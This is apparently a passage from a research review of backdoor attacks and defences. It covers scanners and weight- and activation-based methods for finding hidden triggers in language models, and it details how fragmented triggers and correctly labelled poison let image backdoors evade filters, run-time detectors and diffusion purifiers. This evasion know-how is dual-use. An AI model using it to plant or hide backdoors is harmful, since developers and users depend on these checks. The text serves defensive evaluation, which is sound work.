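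The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. Among the Llama 3.1 models trained on the fixed sentence, it detected 10 of 12, although the strings it recovered had an average similarity of only 0.65 to the true trigger, where 1 means identical. It missed five fixed-sentence models because it either never isolated the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank it among the ten best candidates.

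This method needs a model that has memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. They propose a different test. The defender takes a clean model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model copies the normal behaviour without the backdoor. For any new prompt x, one version of the suspicion score is

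s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(x) − h′_l(x)‖,

where h_l and h′_l are the activations of the clean copy and the suspect model at layer l.

One of their backdoors is close to an all-pieces trigger. The suspect model gives politically slanted answers only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. On a version of the score based on the direction of the activations, prompts with the full trigger scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Near-misses scored 3.7, even though the training had included near-misses with normal answers. An incomplete trigger can therefore leave a trace in the model's activations even when the attacker has trained the model to respond normally to it.

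The gap was far larger for another backdoor, triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, with 204 standard deviations for the trigger and 3.7 for near-misses. The 3.7 figure matters more to a defender who doesn't know the trigger, because a large collection of everyday prompts is more likely to contain a near-miss than the trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of a trusted model that started from the same base. If ΔW is the difference for one weight matrix and x_k is the usual input that token k produces at that layer, then

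σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x_k‖ over the matrices examined

measures how strongly the extra training changed the model's response to that token. Raw values are misleading, because some tokens score highly in any model trained from the same base. Khilar therefore converts them into standard scores,

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for token k among clean models. The output is the alphabetic token of at least three letters with the highest score.

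For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It found one of the trigger's own tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, though attackers who know the method can defeat it. The token may not set off the backdoor by itself, because the training data included phrases that shared part of the trigger's wording but had honest answers. An auditor can still use the token to build longer phrases to test. All the main experiments used a synthetic question-answering task and models with about half a billion parameters or fewer, so the method's performance on large chat models is unknown.

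A recovered trigger fragment is more useful for deciding to reject a model than for filtering its prompts. Khilar suggests that training a model on one trigger probably makes close variants work too. In one of the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found a string that activated the backdoor but did not resemble the true trigger. That string revealed the backdoor, but a filter that deleted only that string would have let the true trigger through.

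## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

Most of the tests so far used triggers designed without considering how a defender might look for them. An attacker who has read about a defence can design around it, for example with a partial trigger. In the best-documented case, the attacker hides the trigger in the training data by never putting all of it in one image.

### Fragments in the training data

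A developer who collects images from strangers can check them for poisoned examples before training the final network. The usual method is to train a trial network on all the images, compare its internal features for the images in each class, discard any group whose features differ from the rest, and train again. The filters Activation Clustering, SCAn, Spectral Signature and SPECTRE all work this way.

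Qi and colleagues give two reasons why poisoned images stand apart from clean ones. The network responds unusually strongly to the trigger, as described earlier, and it learns a separate rule for poisoned images that depends only on the yellow square, not on the stop sign. Their attacks weaken both effects.

In Adaptive-Blend, the trigger is a picture of Hello Kitty blended faintly into the whole photograph. The attacker cuts the trigger into 16 squares and adds a random half of them to each poisoned image. Of these images, 150 get the attacker's label and another 150 keep their true labels. The attacker uses the complete trigger only on the finished network.

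A network that relied only on the trigger would misclassify the 150 correctly labelled images, so it has to use the rest of the picture too. The features of a poisoned image then reflect both, which brings them closer to those of clean images. The random fragments also make the poisoned images less like one another. Two random halves of a 16-piece trigger share only four pieces on average, so the images are less likely to form a compact group.

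Correct labels serve a different purpose in Adaptive-Blend than in training a network to require every piece, where the label depended on whether the trigger was complete. Here, half a trigger may come with either label, so no rule based on the number of pieces fits the data. The complete trigger still works because it is stronger than anything in the training set, with twice as many pieces and less transparency.

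Qi and colleagues measure the separation with the silhouette score. If a is an image's average distance from its own group (poisoned or clean) and b its average distance from the other group, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all images. It was 0.26 for an ordinary blended trigger and 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend. Roughly speaking, the other group was 35% farther away than an image's own group in the first case and 12% farther in the second.

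Their second attack, Adaptive-Patch, uses four small patches. Each poisoned image carries one partly transparent patch, and two thirds of these images keep their true labels. The attacker later shows two of the patches at full strength. The ordinary version of the attack uses the same four patches without the correctly labelled images. The table gives the share of falsely labelled images that each filter removed from CIFAR-10.

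| Filter | Ordinary blended trigger | Adaptive-Blend | Ordinary patches | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 53.8% | 13.3% | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 92.0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 94.7% | 0% |

Activation Clustering found nothing in any of these tests, so its zeros are not evidence that the adaptive design helped. SPECTRE provides the clearest comparison. Qi and colleagues let it discard 225 images, one and a half times the 150 that carried the attacker's label. Against Adaptive-Blend, it found about 10 of the 150, so more than 200 of the discarded images were clean. After the model was retrained on the remaining images, the complete trigger worked on 69.0% of images, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary blended attack.

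### What the fragments contribute

Qi and colleagues also tested the fragments and the correct labels separately.

| Poisoned images | Attack success, no filter | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger, attacker's label only | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Whole trigger, half with true labels | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Fragments, attacker's label only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
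| Fragments, half with true labels | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The attacker needs both trigger fragments and correct labels. Training on fragments alone did not weaken the attack, since the complete trigger still worked on 89.0% of images, but it left two thirds of the poison exposed. Correct labels alone made the attack much weaker, and adding fragments recovered much of that loss. The full design lowered attack success by 12.5 percentage points on an unfiltered network.

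The attacker also needs roughly the right amount of poison. With 50 falsely labelled images instead of 150, Adaptive-Blend worked only 18.1% of the time. With 1,000, the filters began to detect the poison again, because so many examples made the trigger stand out statistically. Adding more correctly labelled images hid the attack better but weakened it, with a success rate of 56.5% at 450 images.

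The evidence is less clear on German road signs. SPECTRE removed none of the adaptive poison, but it also removed none of the ordinary blended poison, so its failure is weak evidence that the adaptation helped. Activation Clustering is a better comparison because it removed 84.8% of the ordinary poison and none of the adaptive poison. Spectral Signature removed 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, but it also discarded about a quarter of the clean images.

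A class-specific Trojan does not evade SPECTRE in the same way. SPECTRE removed all the poison from Tang and colleagues' single-source attack on CIFAR-10, and still removed between 90.0% and 99.3% when Qi and colleagues rebuilt that attack with their four patches. This is probably because every source-class image with a trigger still has the false label, so within that class the trigger alone determines the label.

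### The same attacks at run time

A run-time defence checks incoming images, not the training data. In these attacks, the attacker's incoming images normally carry the strong version of the trigger rather than the fragments used in training. Qi and colleagues tested STRIP, which blends each incoming image with others, at a generous false-alarm rate of 10%. It caught 99.9% of Adaptive-Patch images but only 7.4% of Adaptive-Blend images, fewer than if it had rejected images at random at the same rate.

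The adaptive training explains only a little of that failure. STRIP also missed most images with the ordinary blended trigger, catching 14.3%. A faint pattern across the whole picture seems to fade when STRIP blends in another picture, regardless of how the attacker trained the network.

Qi and colleagues then varied which patches the attacker shows to the Adaptive-Patch network. This is one of the few published measurements of how a weaker trigger affects both attack success and run-time detection in the same backdoored network. They do not report how many attacks succeeded undetected, but the two rates set limits on that number. If a trigger works on 59.7% of images and STRIP catches 35.0%, the attack must succeed undetected on at least 24.7%. The last column gives these limits.

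| Trigger shown | Attack success | Caught by STRIP | Succeeded and escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of patches | 97.5% | 99.0% | 0–1.0% |
| First pair, partly transparent | 59.7% | 35.0% | 24.7–59.7% |
| Second pair of patches | 86.5% | 70.0% | 16.5–30.0% |
| One patch from the second pair | 25.6% | 5.3% | 20.3–25.6% |

Making the first pair more transparent clearly helped the attacker. The attack succeeded over a third less often, but the share that got past STRIP rose from at most 1% to at least 24.7%. Removing a patch from the second pair had no clear benefit, because the two ranges overlap. The weaker signal was harder to detect, but it failed so often that the attacker may have gained nothing.

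The network had trained on single patches, so one patch differed less from its training data than half a yellow square would for a network trained only on whole squares. Even so, the results confirm that a trigger can be weak enough to escape a detector and still work on a useful share of images.

Evidence from other detectors is thinner. *IBD-PSC* (2024) describes a detector that makes five copies of the network, enlarges some parameters in their later layers, and rejects an image if the copies stay confident in the original label. On a network backdoored with Adaptive-Patch, it rejected 4.3% of clean images from the target class and 3.0% of other clean images. SCALE-UP, which brightens the image instead, rejected 93.8% and 25.8% respectively. These are false-alarm rates and don't measure how many attacks each detector catches.

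*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) copies the backdoored network and trains the copy briefly on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy can no longer recognise ordinary objects but still responds to the trigger, so agreement between the copy and the original suggests that the image contains the trigger. The detector also uses a second copy, trained on correct labels, in which the backdoor should be weaker. Because the method examines the image as it arrives, it does not weaken a trigger fragment, but a fragment that fools the original might still be too weak to activate the backdoor in the first copy.

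Xie and colleagues report that the detector was considerably resilient to seven adaptive attacks, but Abad and colleagues got poor results with it on ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after filtering rose from 66.8% when they poisoned 0.5% of the training data to 98.7% when they poisoned 20%. They used the default settings throughout, which may have put the detector at a disadvantage.

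There seem to be no published scores for purifiers on either Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary triggers that look the same. BDMAE missed blended patterns almost entirely, so it would probably miss Adaptive-Blend too, while ZIP and *SemPurify* did better. It is harder to predict how the adaptively trained network would respond to a half-erased trigger, because half of the fragments it was trained on carried the attacker's label and half did not.

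### Hiding from the heatmap

The attacks above target filters that detect separate groups of features. Doan and colleagues considered an attacker who targets *Februus* and tries to keep the trigger out of its heatmap. In their main test, the attacker controls the training and penalises the network whenever an image with the trigger produces a strong heatmap.

On Belgian road signs, a mild penalty made little difference, and *Februus* still removed the trigger. A strong penalty lowered both the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean signs. It also reduced the network's average confidence to below 20%, which a defender could notice. Two variants, one steering the heatmap away from the trigger and one making it random, showed similar trends.

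Doan and colleagues also tried adding noise to the finished image, but enough noise to disrupt the heatmap also stopped the trigger from working. An attacker using a sticker could more practically change only the trigger. They did not test this, but cite *SentiNet*, which found that altering a patch only drew the heatmap towards it.

Doan and colleagues attribute the attacker's losses to a conflict between the two aims. They argue that a trigger strong enough to decide the answer is also strong enough to show up in the heatmap. That is plausible for a trigger that works on every image, but their own class-specific Trojan suggests an easier way around the defence. It got through *Februus* about 15% of the time without being trained to avoid the heatmap. An attacker who makes the answer depend on both the trigger and the stop sign may not have to suppress the heatmap at all.

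An attacker can also use the purifier to do damage, as with the Post-it note that covered a quarter of a German road sign. *Februus* blocked nearly all of those attacks, but the network then misread almost a fifth of the signs. An attacker who only wants the car to miss some stop signs has therefore partly succeeded, even without making it read them as "speed limit". Doan and colleagues point out that people would notice such a large note.

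### Triggers that survive restoration

Zeng and colleagues tried two triggers that might survive *ODPure*, which damages copies of a picture and restores them with a diffusion model. A plain white patch has no fine texture to destroy, so the model may preserve what is left as part of the scene. A sticker of a Poké Ball (a red and white ball) resembles a real object, so the model may repair it.

The table gives the attack success rates after purification, as ranges over two detectors and two datasets.

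| Aim of the attack | Chessboard patch | Poké Ball | Plain white patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabel objects | 1.5–17.4% | 19.8–46.0% | 52.9–72.6% |
| Make objects disappear | 18.9–28.0% | 17.8–35.1% | 24.4–56.4% |
| Invent objects | 0% | 6.7–29.2% | 37.0–57.0% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because all three patches were the same size. *ODPure* stopped every chessboard attack that made the detector report nonexistent objects, but it let through about half of those that used a white patch. In the other two rows, the white patch and the Poké Ball did at least as well as the chessboard in most cases, with roughly a quarter of its area.

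In Zeng and colleagues' results, *ODPure* still cuts the white patch's success by 22% to 56% in relative terms, less than the "over 60%" they claim. Their claim that purification recovers the detector's usefulness is better supported. In one mislabelling attack, purification raised the mean average precision from 4.5% to 44.6%, although the attack still succeeded 62.3% of the time.

These results matter for the stop sign because its yellow square is also a plain patch. Cutting the square into quarters probably does not make it more fragile, since each quarter is as plain as the whole. But Zeng and colleagues trained a new detector for every trigger and always showed it the complete patch, so they did not test partial triggers.

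Some triggers survive diffusion even though they are inconspicuous. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack that uses correctly labelled poisoned images and an invisible trigger. After purification with DataElixir, its success rate fell from 98.3% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10, from 72.4% to 51.2% on larger photographs, and from 97.6% to 81.5% on faces.

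A better-equipped attacker would tune the trigger against the purifier directly. Researchers have already tuned adversarial examples this way. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), such attacks broke DiffPure, the standard diffusion purifier for images, by tracing each pixel's effect through every restoration step. The survey found no published attack of this kind on the two main diffusion purifiers for text, which may only mean that nobody has tried.

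The same method might not break ZIP or *SampDetox*. A road-sign trigger has to work on many images, while an adversarial alteration needs to work on only one. But a backdoor attacker who supplies the network can adapt it as well as the trigger, whereas an adversarial attacker can't change the network.

### How seriously researchers test their own defences

Abad and colleagues found in their review that about 55% of the defence papers from AI conferences and 67% of those from security conferences considered an adaptive attacker. These figures contradict their introduction, where they write that such tests almost never happen. They may have meant strong tests, since the count records only whether a paper considered an adaptive attacker at all, and the examples above vary widely, from retraining the network to choosing a white sticker.

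*IBD-PSC* tested its detector against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. The attacker trained the network to classify clean images correctly even after the detector enlarged the network's parameters, so that clean and attacked images would look alike to the detector. Detection stayed strong for two of three triggers, but for the third, which warps the image slightly, the AUROC fell to 0.819 in the worst case.

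The paper's explanation for this resilience is that the detector chooses which layers to alter after it receives the network, and usually picks different ones from those the attacker trained against. But a fully informed attacker would know this and could train against many choices of layers. The result is good evidence that the defence works against the attack in the main test, but weaker evidence that it would work against everything such an attacker might try.

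Reported scores can differ widely even on ordinary attacks. *IBD-PSC* reported an AUROC of 0.453 for STRIP against the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than guessing. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), which used STRIP to search training data, reported an AUROC above 0.99. The amount of poison, the network and the exact trigger may all have differed. A paper that compares its new defence with only one of these versions of STRIP could make that defence look much better or worse than it is.

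Abad and colleagues found other practices that make defences look better than they are. About 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet collection. The newest of the five most popular test attacks dated from 2021. Only about 5% of the papers reported running time. When the reviewers repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated noticeably for more than half of the defences, so a single good run may be weak evidence that a defence works.

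Purifiers built on diffusion models are especially hard to test, because they add random noise and can restore the same picture differently each time. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked one such purifier by training a substitute network to imitate it. This took about 2,000 GPU-hours and failed, apparently because the substitute did not reproduce the variation. That result alone would have made the purifier look robust, but a second attack succeeded in two days on two GPUs.

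### A fair test of partial triggers

A fair test would separately vary which pieces of the trigger appear in the training images, which pieces the network needs, and which pieces the attacker shows. Most experiments vary these together. The yellow square, cut into four quarters, would be enough for this test. Researchers could train one network on whole squares only, a second to require all four quarters, a third to respond to any one quarter, and a fourth on random halves with mixed labels, as in Adaptive-Blend.

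They would then test each network without a defence on all 16 combinations of quarters, including none. This step is necessary because networks often don't learn the rule the attacker intended, and one quarter alone may be enough to trigger the attack. Repeating the 16 tests with the purifier gives 128 success rates in all. Since the researchers know where they put each quarter, they could also record which ones survive purification. That would supply the removal rates missing from the earlier formula for attack success.

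The attacker should then choose the combination that works best against the defence. With STRIP, anyone who tested only the first pair of patches would report that at most 1% of attacks got through, whereas an attacker free to make the patches more transparent would get at least 24.7% through. The attacker should choose the combination using one set of images and the researchers should measure its success on another, because otherwise a lucky combination will look better than it is.

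A stronger attacker would also tune the trigger and the network with the purifier in place. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers against adversarial alterations and includes two useful checks. It runs an attack through the defence for 60 rounds, then continues to 180 to see if the attack was still improving. It also checks that accuracy does not rise when the attacker may make larger changes, since a rise would suggest a faulty attack rather than a strong defence. It scores each defence on the most successful attack for each input.

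Alongside attack success, the researchers should report:

- how often the network classifies purified attack images correctly;
- clean accuracy with the defence running, both on the backdoored network and on an honest one;
- how often purified clean images receive the attacker's label, so that damage to the picture doesn't pass for a working trigger;
- the share of images rejected, if the system can refuse to answer, and the time taken for each image.

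Abad and colleagues add that every defence in a comparison should get the same tuning effort. The purifier should also be built without advance knowledge of the attacks. To avoid such knowledge, Yu and colleagues used a ready-made restoration model in *SemPurify* and did not adjust it on images from the backdoor tests.

The test needs several networks of each kind and several purifications of each image. If a randomised purifier fails independently on 5% of attempts and a car's camera takes ten pictures of the same sign, there is about a 40% chance of at least one failure. Whether that matters depends on how the car combines its readings, so the test should count failures per encounter with a sign as well as per image.

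The basic version of this test is practical to run. *SemPurify* takes about half a second per image and does not use the network it protects, so the same purified images can be used to test all four networks. With 1,000 images for each of the 16 combinations, one round of purification would take a little over two hours. *ODPure* takes about 15 seconds per image, so the same round would take nearly three days. Tuning the attack through either purifier would take much longer.
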